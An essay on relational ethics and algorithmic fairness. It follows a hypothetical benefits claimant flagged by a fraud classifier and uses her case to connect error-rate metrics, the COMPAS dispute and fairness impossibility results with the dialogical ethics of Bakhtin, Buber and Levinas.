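# Relational ethics and the machine classification of people

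## How machines classify people and how their fairness is usually judged

Relational ethics is a family of theories that treat relations between people as basic to explaining what is right or just. It includes ethical theories built on dialogue and on care, the southern African moral tradition of ubuntu, the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane's critique of algorithmic injustice, and the view that equality is about people relating to one another as equals. Its proponents have applied it to machine learning systems that sort people into classes such as "high risk", "likely fraud" or "suitable candidate". But those who build and audit such systems usually judge their fairness by comparing error rates between groups.

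### From old records to a decision

A classifier is a program that assigns people to classes using patterns learned from records of other people. Suppose a benefits agency wants one to help it find overpayments. It starts with past claims that its staff checked by hand. The facts on file before each check, such as rent, household size, hours worked and changes of address, are called features. From the result of each check, the agency chooses a label, the outcome that the program will learn to predict.

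Choosing the label takes judgement. The agency may care about fraud, but fraud requires intent, which the files don't record. They do record overpayments, many of which come from honest mistakes or the agency's own errors. So the agency trains the program on "overpaid" and calls the result a fraud score. The records also cover only the claims that somebody chose to check. If staff used to look harder at people who rent rooms from relatives, the files will contain more overpayments to them, whether or not the agency overpays them more often.

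In training, software adjusts a formula until its output matches the labels in the old records as closely as possible. The agency then feeds a new claimant's features into the formula and gets a risk score, say 0.31. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the outcome occurs, so that about 31 in 100 claimants who score 0.31 turn out to have received too much. The score describes a group of people with similar files, but it is easily misread as a measure of one person's honesty.

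The agency sets a threshold and acts only on scores above it. If scores are calibrated, a threshold of 0.2 treats one missed overpayment as four times as bad as one needless investigation, since at that score there are four correctly paid claimants for every overpaid one. The agency cannot get this ratio from patterns in the old records. For the risk scores that American courts use, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that a missed re-offender is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. On calibrated scores, that range would put the threshold between about 0.28 and 0.06. The agency may then leave the decision to the software or give it to an official who sees the score before deciding.

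### One claimant and two groups

Maureen cleans offices on irregular shifts and rents a room from her sister. Her score of 0.31 is above the agency's threshold of 0.2, so the agency flags her claim. It sends her a letter saying she is under investigation and stops her payments for six weeks while an investigator reads her bank statements. The agency had always paid her the right amount.

She belongs to Group A, one of two groups of claimants. The arithmetic is the same whether the claimants are divided by ethnicity or by whether they were born in the country.

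| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Overpaid | 100 | 50 |
| Flagged | 200 | 100 |
| Flagged and overpaid | 60 | 30 |
| Flagged but correctly paid | 140 | 70 |
| Overpaid but not flagged | 40 | 20 |
| Precision | 60 of 200 = 30% | 30 of 100 = 30% |
| Detection rate | 60 of 100 = 60% | 30 of 50 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 140 of 900 = 15.6% | 70 of 950 = 7.4% |

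Precision is the share of flagged people who have the property. The detection rate is the share of people with the property whom the classifier flags, and the false negative rate is the share it misses, here 40% in both groups. The false positive rate is the share of people *without* the property whom the classifier flags. Any of these becomes a fairness metric when someone compares it between groups to judge the classifier.

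The agency can truthfully report that flagged people in both groups are equally likely to have been overpaid, and that the flags catch the same share of overpayments in each group. But a claimants' association can point out that a correctly paid person in Group A is more than twice as likely to be investigated as one in Group B.

The agency could equalise the false positive rates too by lowering the threshold for Group B until 15.6% of correctly paid claimants there also got a letter, which would mean about 78 more needless investigations. Or it could raise the threshold for Group A and miss more of the overpayments there. Either way, the detection rates would no longer be equal, and people with the same score would be treated differently depending on their group. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) study the general trade-off between the decision-maker's gains and a measure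 of fairness between groups. They prove that the best available compromises use a separate threshold for each group. Under some fairness metrics, those compromises even favour people with a lower probability of success over people with a higher one.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known dispute over such figures concerned COMPAS, a commercial tool that scored American defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of recidivism, or reoffending. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2022) dates the start of the dispute to May 2016, when journalists at the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

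ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The journalists obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, matched them with court and jail records, and looked for a new arrest within two years. They counted every score above 4 as "higher risk". Among defendants with no new arrest, 45% of Black defendants had received a higher-risk score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who did re-offend, 48% of white defendants had received a low-risk score, compared with 28% of Black defendants.

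In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe, the company behind the tool, "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. It argued that the scores predicted equally well for both races, and ProPublica's own tables roughly support this, since 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants rated higher-risk re-offended. Some critics complained that a cut-off of 4 was too low, but Chouldechova found a large gap in error rates at 7 as well. So the two sides could accept each other's numbers, but they disagreed about which ones should be equal. Kong (2025), in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, traces this to a clash of moral views: ProPublica's complaint assumes that the burden of misclassification should fall equally on both races, while Northpointe thought it enough that a given score carried the same risk whoever received it.

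Why not have both? Chouldechova answered with one equation. Write *p* for the base rate (the share of a group that has the property), PPV for precision, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. Then

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \cdot (1-FNR)$$

For Group A this gives 0.1/0.9 × 0.7/0.3 × 0.6, or 15.6%. For Group B only the first fraction changes, to 0.05/0.95, which gives 7.4%. If precision and detection are equal across the groups, the last two factors cancel in the ratio of the false positive rates, so that ratio depends only on the base rates. A more accurate score would spare many people in both groups a needless letter, but unless it made no false accusations, correctly paid people in Group A would still face 2.1 times the risk of those in Group B.

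In the Broward data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If COMPAS had been equally precise for both groups and had flagged the same share of re-offenders in each, those rates would have made the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times that for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mostly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black re-offenders (72% against 52%). The base rates measure new arrests, so if the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference comes from policing.

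Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about the scores themselves, before anybody applies a threshold. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, the average score of people with the property is the same in both groups, and the average score of people without it is also the same in both groups. All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal.

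The benefits agency example shows why. Let *x* be the average score of correctly paid claimants and *y* the average score of overpaid ones, with both averages the same in the two groups. Calibration requires the scores in a group to add up to the number of overpaid people in it. So 900*x* + 100*y* = 100 in Group A, and 950*x* + 50*y* = 50 in Group B. These reduce to 9*x* + *y* = 1 and 19*x* + *y* = 1. The only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which means the score never errs. Kleinberg and his co-authors also showed that all three conditions can be approximately met only if one of the two exceptions approximately holds. The theorem covers any way of assigning scores, including human judgement, so handing the job back to officials would not avoid the problem.

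Even the metrics on Northpointe's side of the argument can conflict. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, point out that perfectly calibrated scores can give unequal precision once a threshold turns them into decisions, because the mix of scores above the threshold can differ between groups. If the flagged people in one group mostly score 0.25 and those in the other mostly score 0.6, each score is accurate, but a flag is more likely to be correct in the second group.

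### Who gets scored now

The controversy over COMPAS is in the past, but classifying people by algorithm has spread well beyond the courts. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, writes that algorithms now determine who gets credit and job interviews. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, add that algorithms are also used to identify criminal suspects and in border control.

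A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can do the same job without training on an employer's own files. A recruiter pastes in a CV, asks for a mark out of ten and interviews everybody who gets more than seven. The mark is a score, and seven is the threshold. An auditor with later records of who performed well at work could count errors by group, as for the benefits agency. But the recruiter hasn't chosen an outcome for the mark to predict, so it is harder to say what a correct mark would be.

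Britain has a similar case to Maureen's. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), the Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that identifies claims to Universal Credit, a state benefit, for review, and says that staff will make all the decisions. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that these checks can reveal possible fraud, or that a claimant receives too much or too little, so a flag may lead to the state owing the claimant money. A member of parliament asked the department how many claims AI had referred for investigation, with rates by protected characteristic (traits such as race or disability). According to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department replied on 22 October that it does not use AI or machine learning to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation, and it gave no rates.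 By that account, Maureen's agency goes further than the British one, because a flag there opens a fraud investigation.

Grazioso and colleagues note that the European Union's duties for many high-risk AI systems, which include examining data for bias, apply from 2 December 2027, but that the law doesn't specify how to measure the bias. A classifier can pass separate tests for race and sex and still perform badly for Black women. Auditors can respond by examining smaller groups, but Ferrara points out that a single figure for a small group is mostly noise. If Group B had 100 claimants, with ten flagged and three of those overpaid, its precision would be 30%, and just one more overpaid claimant among the ten would raise it to 40%.

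### What the comparison of rates assumes

Choosing a metric means taking an ethical position, and three such positions matter for what follows. Consequentialism is the view that the right choice is the one with the best overall results. A consequentialist would weigh the money recovered against the investigators' wages and the weeks that people like Maureen go without income, and pick the threshold with the best total. Rights-based ethics is the view that each person has claims that may not be overridden merely for a better total result. Maureen might have a claim to keep her income until somebody has evidence about her own conduct, however much the agency would save by stopping it early.

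Distributive equality is the view that equality concerns how goods, opportunities or burdens are shared out. According to Kong, most research on fair machine learning assumes this view, usually without stating it. The view fits the statistics well because burdens that can be counted can be compared. Chouldechova multiplies the gap in false positive rates by the severity of the penalty. If a flag stops payments for six weeks, a correctly paid claimant in Group A loses on average 0.93 weeks of income to a false flag, and one in Group B loses 0.44. The size and even the direction of such a gap depend on what the agency does with the flag. Some courts, for example, use risk scores to decide who gets extra support, so a high score brings a benefit. Wilms and Heitz therefore measure unfairness by the effects of decisions on people, which may differ between those who have the property and those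 who don't.

This still treats each decision as a separate event with a loss attached. Green objects that a method confined to isolated decisions cannot take account of the inequalities around them. Kong objects that a fair distribution is only part of equality, which also depends on whether people can relate to one another as equals.

Even if the agency equalised whichever rate its critics preferred, Maureen would still have learned of the investigation from a letter. An official would still have seen a number about her before hearing from her, and she might still find nobody who could tell her where it came from. An auditor could not learn any of this from the rates in the table. What does such sorting do to the relation between Maureen and the people who decide about her, and could it wrong her even if the agency had paid her too much?

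## What makes an ethical theory relational

Anyone who thinks the agency wronged Maureen by how it dealt with her, regardless of what she lost, needs a theory in which relations can be right or wrong in themselves. Thaddeus Metz and Sarah Clark Miller, in *The International Encyclopedia of Ethics* (2016), place such theories between two more familiar kinds. An individualist starts from properties a person has on her own, such as the capacity for pleasure or rational choice. A holist starts from a group, such as a people or an ecosystem. A relationalist starts from how one being interacts with another. So an individualist might locate the wrong in Maureen's six weeks of hardship, a holist in damage to the community, and a relationalist in the interaction between her and the agency.

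But people use the word "relational" for at least three different claims, and support for one of them isn't automatically support for the others.

### Persons, knowledge and value

The *person claim* is that relations with others make people who they are. In *Algorithmic injustice*, Birhane (2021) cites the phrase "I am because we are", the philosopher John Mbiti's summary of ubuntu. The paper also cites the Russian philosopher Mikhail Bakhtin's view that we form a coherent image of ourselves only by encountering others.

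The *knowledge claim* is that we come to know people by engaging with them. Following the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, Birhane contrasts "book learning", which people get by reasoning about the world from a distance, with wisdom, which they get from lived experience. Birhane also draws on the cognitive scientist Hanne De Jaegher, who compares knowing to loving because both take place between two particular parties, and it matters who they are. If that is right, an official who has read Maureen's file and her score may still know very little about her.

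The *value claim* is that relations themselves make acts or institutions right or wrong. Anderson (1999), in *What Is the Point of Equality?*, argues that two people are equals when each accepts an obligation to justify their actions by principles acceptable to the other. Two neighbours on the same income are not equals in this sense if one has to grovel for theirs. *Not all biases are bad*, a paper on machine learning in radiology, applies the value claim to algorithms, counting an algorithm as unjust if people use it for aims that undermine equal respect among patients, whether or not it is biased in a technical sense.

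None of these claims entails another. A utilitarian, who holds that only happiness matters in itself, can agree that relations make us who we are and value them for the happiness they bring. Metz and Miller note that some African philosophers treat relations as merely a means to well-being. A con artist accepts the knowledge claim in practice, since he gets to know his victim through long, attentive conversation, but he values the relation only for the money.

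Anderson's case for equality needs only the value claim. It rests on the assertion that all competent adults are equally moral agents, able to take responsibility, cooperate on principles of justice and form a conception of their own good. Her case would survive if people acquired these powers alone on separate islands and met afterwards. However, Cossette-Lefebvre (2024), in *Equal Societies, Autonomous Lives*, reports the view that relational egalitarians start from people's "social embeddedness". They do, in the sense that equality would have no point among hermits who never met. But Anderson's argument requires only that people live among others, not that others made them who they are.

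Anderson's view also shows that Metz and Miller's definition is rather narrow. They define relationalism as a view about moral status, or what makes a being matter morally at all. Anderson seems to base that status on abilities that each adult has, which would make her an individualist about status and a relationalist about equality. She counts as a relational theorist only on the broader definition, which requires relations to be basic to explaining what is right *or just*.

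Birhane makes all three claims, though she states the value claim in two ways. She wants ethics to protect the welfare of the people algorithms harm most and to challenge hierarchies of power. A consequentialist who gives extra weight to the worst off could accept the first aim, so only the second is clearly about relations.

| Theory | Person claim | Knowledge claim | Value claim |
|---|---|---|---|
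| Dialogical ethics | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Care ethics | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ubuntu | Usually | Not needed | Yes |
| Birhane's critique | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Relational equality | Not needed | Not needed | Yes |

Ubuntu theories usually draw on African metaphysics and religion, but Metz's does not. According to Mofolo, in *Africanity of Thaddeus Metz's Relational Moral Theory*, Metz deliberately left them out to build a theory he could defend both within Africa and beyond it.

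### Relativism, relational autonomy and directed duties

Relational ethics doesn't imply moral relativism, the view that a moral judgement is true only relative to the standards of some culture or person. Whether you owe Maureen help with her rent may depend on whether you are her sister, but not on who is judging. Birhane's claim that what a society deems fair changes with time and culture could be mistaken for relativism, but Birhane adds that this is "not a call to relativism", only an objection to final answers. The denial is believable because Birhane also wants to undo historical injustices, and a relativist would have trouble calling a practice unjust if the society that practised it approved of it.

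Relational autonomy is closer, since its theorists start from the person claim. Autonomy here means governing oneself, or acting on motives and values that are one's own. Baumann (2008) quotes Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, who call an account of autonomy relational if it holds that "persons are socially embedded" and that their identities form within social relationships. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* distinguishes causal from constitutive accounts. On a causal account, relations with parents, teachers and friends help or hinder people in becoming autonomous. On a constitutive account, autonomy partly *consists* in living under the right social conditions. Marina Oshana, for example, argues that an enslaved person cannot be autonomous, whatever his state of mind, because he lacks the power to direct his own life.

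These are all accounts of something that an individual has or lacks. Cossette-Lefebvre points out that theorists of relational autonomy look for the conditions under which a person is autonomous, while relational egalitarians look for the conditions under which a society treats people as equals. The two aims can conflict, because people sometimes choose subordinate positions. Khader (2020) argues in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* that constitutive accounts give perverse results when people use autonomy to limit paternalism. If autonomy requires decent social conditions, people who live in bad conditions lack autonomy, and an official might conclude that a claimant in hardship isn't autonomous enough for her wishes to count.

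R. Jay Wallace uses "relational" in yet another sense. In a 2019 interview about his book *The Moral Nexus* for the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight*, he gives the example of promising a friend comments on a manuscript. The promise creates a *directed duty*, which the promiser owes to that friend in particular, and a matching claim, which the friend holds against the promiser. Wallace thinks all morality between persons has this structure, even between strangers, so that you owe it to people on the pavement not to block their way.

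Kumar (2020), in a review also titled *The Moral Nexus*, lists three marks of such a duty. First, it constrains what the agent may decide to do, whereas an ordinary reason is only weighed against other reasons. Second, the person with the claim may resent a breach and is in a privileged position to forgive it. Third, the duty binds this particular agent, so you may not break a promise in order to urge other people to keep theirs.

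This is close to a theory of rights, and Wallace accepts that it amounts to a form of deontology, in which there are things people may not do even for a better result. The "relation" is the link between a duty and a claim, which requires no affection or shared history. On this view, if Maureen has a claim to keep her income, she has it against the agency in particular. A relational egalitarian could go further and object to the whole arrangement because it keeps some citizens under constant suspicion from others, even if every official kept every duty to her. The two views aren't sharply separate, though, since Anderson's equals owe each other justifications, an idea that would fit well within Wallace's theory.

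Kumar doubts that every wrong wrongs somebody in particular. He thinks that well-off people who give nothing to relieve poverty act wrongly, but without wronging any particular poor person. Wallace answers that each person in need has a claim that each well-off person contribute a fair share. Kumar finds this implausible and prefers to say that the well-off act in a way they could not justify to people in need. This explanation is still relational, but it doesn't require anyone to hold a claim. The difference could matter for classifiers. If an agency's scores made a whole neighbourhood reluctant to apply for benefits, it might be hard to say whose claim the agency had breached, but much easier to say that it could not justify the practice to the residents.

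### From what forms people to what deserves protection

The person claim, that relations make us who we are, does not by itself establish the value claim, that we ought to protect them. Philosophers usually trace this objection to David Hume, who complained in the eighteenth century that writers move from what *is* to what *ought to be* without explaining the step.

The step here needs a further premise, that whatever makes people who they are deserves protection. That premise is false, because wars and famines make people who they are and don't deserve protection. Maureen's six weeks without income would be another example if they left her afraid of every official envelope. And if relations form everybody, they form the child of a cruel household as much as the child of a kind one, so we can't judge which household is better from this fact alone. Nor can an agency use it to decide whether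 to adopt a classifier, since its dealings with claimants will shape them either way.

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor made a similar distinction in the dispute between liberals and their "communitarian" critics. According to Iizuka, in *チャールズ・テイラーの人間存在論*, a Japanese study of his thought, Taylor complained that the two sides had argued at cross-purposes, because the communitarians cared about what human beings are while most of the debate was over which social arrangements to support. The two questions are connected, but answering one doesn't settle the other. You can believe that communities form people and still want strong individual rights, perhaps because you have seen how much power a community has over a person.

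One way relational theorists can respond is by supplying a better premise. Persons matter and can't develop without certain relations, so there is reason to protect *those* relations. This is a good argument, and it fits the causal accounts of autonomy. But relations are valuable here as a means to the development of persons, and an individualist could accept all of this.

Defenders of ubuntu can reply that "person" is already a term of value. In much African thought, Metz and Miller explain, to become a real person is to achieve human excellence, and people do that by living communally. The argument therefore doesn't have to derive a value from a fact, because its premise already contains the value. But anyone who doubts that communal living is excellent will then doubt the premise.

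Birhane is suspicious of the gap between facts and values, and treats the separation of ethical values from scientific work as part of a "rational" worldview that data scientists have inherited. This suspicion has some merit, since saying that a letter humiliated Maureen both describes the letter and criticises it. But "her relations formed her" describes without evaluating, since it is equally true of people whether others humiliated or loved them.

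Anderson uses the fact of dependence more modestly, as an objection to a rival theory and not as proof of what good relations are like. She criticises "luck egalitarians", who want society to compensate people for undeserved bad luck. She argues that they take self-sufficiency as the norm and treat those who give up paid work to look after dependants as if they had an expensive taste for charity. But everybody depends on the care of others for long periods, and somebody has to provide it, so this norm could not hold for everyone.

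The remaining option is to argue for the value claim directly, as Metz and Anderson do. This seems the most promising course, but there is still a lot to do. In *Relational Ethics*, a description of her own research, Miller writes that few scholars have tried to understand what human connectedness as such means for moral norms.

### Relations that form people and oppress them

Even a sound argument for the value claim would not show which relations are good. The philosopher Thomas Hill described a "deferential wife" who buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his job, and counts her own interests as less important than his, when she forms any at all. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* discusses her alongside the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's examples of women in India who stayed with violent husbands. One of them, Vasanti, thought the abuse was painful and bad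 but part of a woman's lot. Philosophers use the term *adaptive preferences* for cases where people adjust what they want to what they can get.

Cases like that of the deferential wife are particularly awkward for relational theories. Her marriage helped to make her who she is, and her husband engages with her every day and may know her better than anybody. A bare rule to preserve relations would favour leaving the marriage as it is. Asking her won't settle the matter either, since the marriage shaped the values she would draw on to answer.

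Something similar could happen between an agency and a claimant. Suppose Maureen learns that irregular hours raise her score. She starts turning down extra shifts, thanks the investigator for being quick, and comes to think that people like her ought to expect these checks. These changes make her relation with the agency smoother but arguably worse.

Metz and Miller raise the same worry about whole traditions. The Confucian "Three Bonds" set ruler above minister, father above son and, traditionally, husband above wife, although most contemporary Confucians stress that the bonds should benefit both parties. In African ethics, a duty to share a way of life is troubling if that way of life is patriarchal. Some philosophers reply that people truly share a way of life only when they choose it freely.

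Every relational theorist needs a criterion of a good relation, and it is hard to find one that keeps the theory relational. If a good relation is just one that makes each party happier or more autonomous, then happiness or autonomy explains why the relation is good, and the theory has become individualist. The appeal to free choice comes close to this. If the criterion is about how people relate, it will have to rule out some relations that everybody in them endorses, and its defenders will have to explain why.

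The theories use different criteria. In dialogical ethics, the criterion is whether each person can address the other and get an answer. Care ethicists look at whether people notice and meet the needs of those who depend on them. In ubuntu, as Metz interprets it, people should share a way of life and care about the quality of one another's lives. Relational egalitarians want people to stand as equals, so that nobody has to "bow and scrape" to get a hearing. Birhane looks at what happens to the people a system harms most and to the inequalities of power around it. A kind investigator who phoned Maureen, learned how her shifts worked and then privately decided what was best for her would do fairly well by the standard of care but badly by the standard of equality.

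## Dialogical ethics: Bakhtin, Buber and Levinas

The kind investigator at least phoned Maureen. A defender of dialogical ethics would give some credit for the call, but would ask whether anything Maureen said could have changed the decision.

The view comes mainly from Bakhtin and two Jewish philosophers, Martin Buber, who was born in Austria, and Emmanuel Levinas, who moved from Lithuania to France. All three thought, for different reasons, that describing people is a poor substitute for talking with them. None of them wrote about classifiers.

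### Bakhtin on unfinished people

Bakhtin developed his view of persons in a book on Dostoevsky, which he published in 1929 and expanded in 1963 as *Problems of Dostoevsky's Poetics*. A novelist can usually tell the reader things about a character that the character cannot dispute, such as that he is a miser and always will be. Bakhtin thought Dostoevsky had given up this privilege. Dostoevsky's characters hear what others think of them and answer back. In a review of the book, the Soviet politician and critic Anatoly Lunacharsky (1929) quotes Bakhtin's remark that the hero's consciousness is "not reduced to the status of an object".

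Bakhtin argued that living people haven't said their last word, so any description of them that claims to be complete is wrong at least about that. He also thought that when others decide the truth about someone behind his back, they degrade him, even if they have the facts right.

One of his examples is a prediction in *The Brothers Karamazov*. Alyosha offers two hundred roubles to a poor captain whom Alyosha's brother has humiliated, and the captain tramples on the notes. Alyosha then explains to his friend Lise why the captain will certainly take the money the next day. Lise asks whether it isn't contemptuous to pick over the captain's soul like this, as if from above, and to be so sure of what he will do. Alyosha says it isn't, because he and Lise are no better than the captain.

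The captain does accept help later, so Alyosha was roughly right, but Lise was never worried that he might be wrong. This matters because agencies usually defend their scores as accurate. Birhane, who draws on Bakhtin, attacks that defence in *Automating Ambiguity* (2021), arguing that nobody can predict complex behaviour precisely, even in principle. Lise's objection doesn't depend on that claim.

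The agency's better reply is that a score of 0.31 isn't the last word about anybody, since the agency paid 69 in 100 such claimants correctly. That is true of the score, but the agency then applied a threshold, stopped Maureen's payments, and for six weeks treated the question as closed enough to act on.

### Theoretism

Bakhtin had made a related complaint in *Toward a Philosophy of the Act*, a manuscript of 1919–1921 that lay in a storeroom until 1972. He attacked the followers of Kant who then dominated German philosophy and who held that the theoretical sciences constitute the world we know. Bakhtin thought that every act has a content that anyone can state in general terms, but is also something that one person does once, at a particular time and place. He called the mistake of treating the general content as the whole act *theoretism*.

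In ethics, a person who looks up the rule that covers a case still has to make the decision themselves. Bakhtin expresses this by saying that nobody has an "alibi in existence". He says that my signature binds me to a contract, not the contract's wording.

"Suspend all claims scoring above 0.2" is a general rule, but stopping Maureen's rent money this Tuesday is somebody's act. An official who tells her that the system did it is claiming an alibi. Maureen also loses something when she is reduced to a file. It might record fourteen changes in her working hours, which the system can compare with other files, but it won't show that she swapped half of those shifts to take her sister to hospital.

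Bakhtin's charge is more convincing as a claim about responsibility than as a rejection of rules. However good a rule is, someone still has to answer for applying it to a particular person. He can't sensibly mean that officials should do without rules, because two claimants with the same facts would then get different answers depending on who opened the file.

### Buber on You and It

In *I and Thou*, Buber (1923) distinguishes two attitudes that people can take to whatever they meet. In the *I-It* attitude, I experience something, note its properties and use it. In the *I-You* attitude ("I-Thou" in older translations), I face someone as a whole and let them affect me. The same person can be You one moment and It the next. Buber says that I can pick out the colour of a friend's hair or the way he talks, and that I have to do this again and again, but while I do it he is no longer You.

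Polite wording won't turn one attitude into the other. In the translation on the Bureau of Public Secrets website, Buber warns that saying "Thou" is "by no means the same" as meaning it, since a speaker may still intend only to experience and use the other person. So the agency could open its letter with "Dear Maureen, you matter to us" without addressing her in Buber's sense.

A score looks like a clear case of Buber's It. Walter Kaufmann explains in a note to his translation of *I and Thou* that whatever I remember, discuss or analyse "has lapsed into the past and is an object". Maureen's score is an analysis of her past that draws on other people's pasts.

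The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Martin Buber* treats the distinction between I-Thou and I-It relations as the key to Buber's mature thought, including his support for a binational Jewish and Arab Palestine. It also mentions that Martin Luther King cited *I and Thou* in his 1963 *Letter from Birmingham Jail*. King objected that segregation replaces an I-Thou relation with an I-It relation and reduces persons to things. This is an early use of Buber against an official system for sorting people. However, segregation also ranked people, and Buber's distinction doesn't capture that part of the wrong.

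It is hard to derive a duty from this. Buber thought an I-You meeting comes partly by grace and nobody can bring one about by looking for it. If so, the agency can't owe Maureen such a meeting. At most, it could have a duty not to make one impossible, for example by leaving her with nobody to talk to.

### Levinas on the face

Levinas holds that another person always exceeds whatever idea I have of them. He uses the term *face* for the way people present themselves beyond my ideas, not for their physical features. Kølle (2026), in *Levinas's Ethics in the Age of Social Media*, quotes his remark that the best way to meet someone is "not even to notice the color of his eyes", because once I am describing the person I have stopped relating to them. Levinas also says that the face's first words are "Thou shalt not kill", a command that makes me responsible before I have agreed to anything.

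Levinas's ethics has a historical background. He lost most of his family in the Holocaust, and Kølle reads him as resisting the identity papers and racial profiles that reduce a person to a type before anyone uses violence against them.

Buber's relation is mutual, whereas Levinas thinks I owe the other person a response whether or not they owe me one. Levinas's version suits a public agency better, because the agency's duty to hear a claimant then doesn't depend on her having been honest with it.

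Still, the fact that a person exceeds every category can't by itself make it wrong to categorise them, because a pebble exceeds its description too. A geologist who labels a pebble "quartz" leaves out its shape, its weight and the beach it came from, but doesn't wrong it. The difference must be that Maureen can say something about her label. Much of Levinas's argument therefore depends on speech, which is also where he comes closest to Bakhtin and Buber.

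### The argument against classification

None of the three set out an argument against classifiers, but their ideas support one:

1. A classifier describes a person without addressing them.
2. An institution uses the description to settle something about them.
3. Settling a person's case without their answer denies their standing as a partner in dialogue.
4. It is wrong to deny people that standing.

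So the institution wrongs the person it classifies, whatever its error rates. The last premise repeats the value claim, and without it the other premises would only describe what happens.

Bjerring and Busch (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and identity*, give a reason to think that a classifier describes people without addressing them. A learning algorithm represents each person as a list of numbers and compares it with other people's lists. Suppose a camera catches Peter putting an apple in his pocket. He may be stealing, he may think the apples are free, or he may be saving his children from starvation. On one view of personal identity, which of these he is doing depends on the story of his life. Bjerring and Busch argue that algorithms give such stories no special weight. Algorithms also often rely on properties in which people wouldn't recognise themselves.

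Maureen supplied much of her file herself, as the agency could object, but she did so in answer to other questions. She told the agency how many hours she had worked, and nobody told her that weekly changes in those hours would count towards a suspicion of fraud.

Whether the description settles anything depends on the institution. The British department says a flag settles only whose claim its staff look at. Maureen's agency let the flag settle whether she would have an income for six weeks. If it had kept paying her and asked about her shifts, the same score would have settled very little. The argument is therefore much stronger against some uses of a score than against the score itself.

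Settling a case without hearing the person's answer surely does not always deny their standing. If the agency drew one claim in ten by lot for review, it would choose people without hearing from them, but it would assert nothing about them that they could contradict. The premise should therefore cover only cases where an institution acts against someone because of what it believes about them. Nor can it require the agency to warn people before every check, because a real fraudster would use the warning to destroy evidence. But the agency can investigate in secret and still hear the suspect before it decides, and it needn't believe what the suspect says.

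With that restriction, the argument seems sound to anyone who accepts its last premise. It also implies, in answer to the earlier question, that the agency could wrong Maureen even if it had overpaid her. Suppose its staff had averaged her hours wrongly and overpaid her by £40 a week. The flag would have been correct, but she would still have lost her income before she could explain. The agency would have wronged her in the same way that a court wrongs a guilty man by convicting him without letting him speak.

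People with *low* scores might also have a complaint. The agency may be underpaying some of them, and nobody checks because their scores are low.

### The objection that every institution classifies

A benefits agency can't pay anybody without deciding who counts as a tenant, a carer or a single person. Maureen asked the agency to classify her when she made her claim. If placing people in categories wrongs them, the agency wronged her even by paying her, and would also have wronged her if clerks had done the work with index cards. Smuha (2022), in *The human condition in an algorithmized world*, concedes that people can apply a rule thoughtlessly without a computer, and gives the "not-so-hypothetical" example of a university that rejects a master's paper because it is two pages too long.

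This is the strongest objection to dialogical ethics as a guide to institutions, and both Buber and Levinas accept much of it.

Buber writes that "without *It* man cannot live", but adds that someone who lives with It alone isn't human. He sees room for You even in institutions, and in *I and Thou* he criticises people who divide their lives between institutions and private feelings. He describes a statesman or businessman who knows that he can't meet everyone as You without ruining his work, but does so as far as he can and works out the limit afresh each day. This is an attractive picture of a good official, but nobody could audit the official's judgement, because only he knows where the limit lay that day.

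Levinas accepts that people have to be compared, although he holds that each person is beyond comparison. If one other person and I were alone in the world, I would owe that person everything. But there is always a third person, who is just as much an other to me, and what I give to one I can't give to the other. So I have to compare them and ask whose need comes first. Pautasso (2025), in *Giustizia, responsabilità, singolarità*, an Italian study of Levinas and predictive justice, finds a shift between Levinas's two main books. In *Totality and Infinity* (1961), justice grows out of the relation to one other person. In *Otherwise than Being* (1974), it comes from the need to balance responsibility for that person against the third person's claims. Pautasso also quotes Levinas as saying that anyone who talks of justice has to accept judges, institutions and a state, and with them a certain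 amount of violence.

Buber thinks we can't live without classification, but for Levinas we can also *owe* it to people. The other 1,999 claimants in the agency's files have faces too, and some of them may be receiving too little because of mistakes in someone else's favour. An agency that refused to compare claims would be failing them. This defeats any dialogical argument against classification as such.

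This still leaves a condition on how institutions classify people. If the agency may compare people only because each of them has a claim on it, it must let them state those claims. They must be able to respond to how they are classified, and their response must be able to change the result.

On this view, the chance to answer would have to come before the harm, since a successful appeal in week seven doesn't help with the rent in week two. Whoever hears the answer would need the power to act on it. Maureen would also have to be able to dispute the category as well as the entries in her file. She could say "I didn't work those hours" to correct an entry, or "Everybody who cleans offices has hours like mine" to object to treating irregular hours as a sign of anything.

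Phoning every flagged claimant before stopping any payments seems practical. The agency flagged 300 of its 2,000 claimants, and a half-hour call to each would take 150 hours, or about four weeks of one official's time. If the agency stopped payments before making the calls, the 210 flagged claimants who had received the right amount would lose a total of 1,260 weeks of income. A much larger agency would need more officials to make the calls, but it would also have more staff available.

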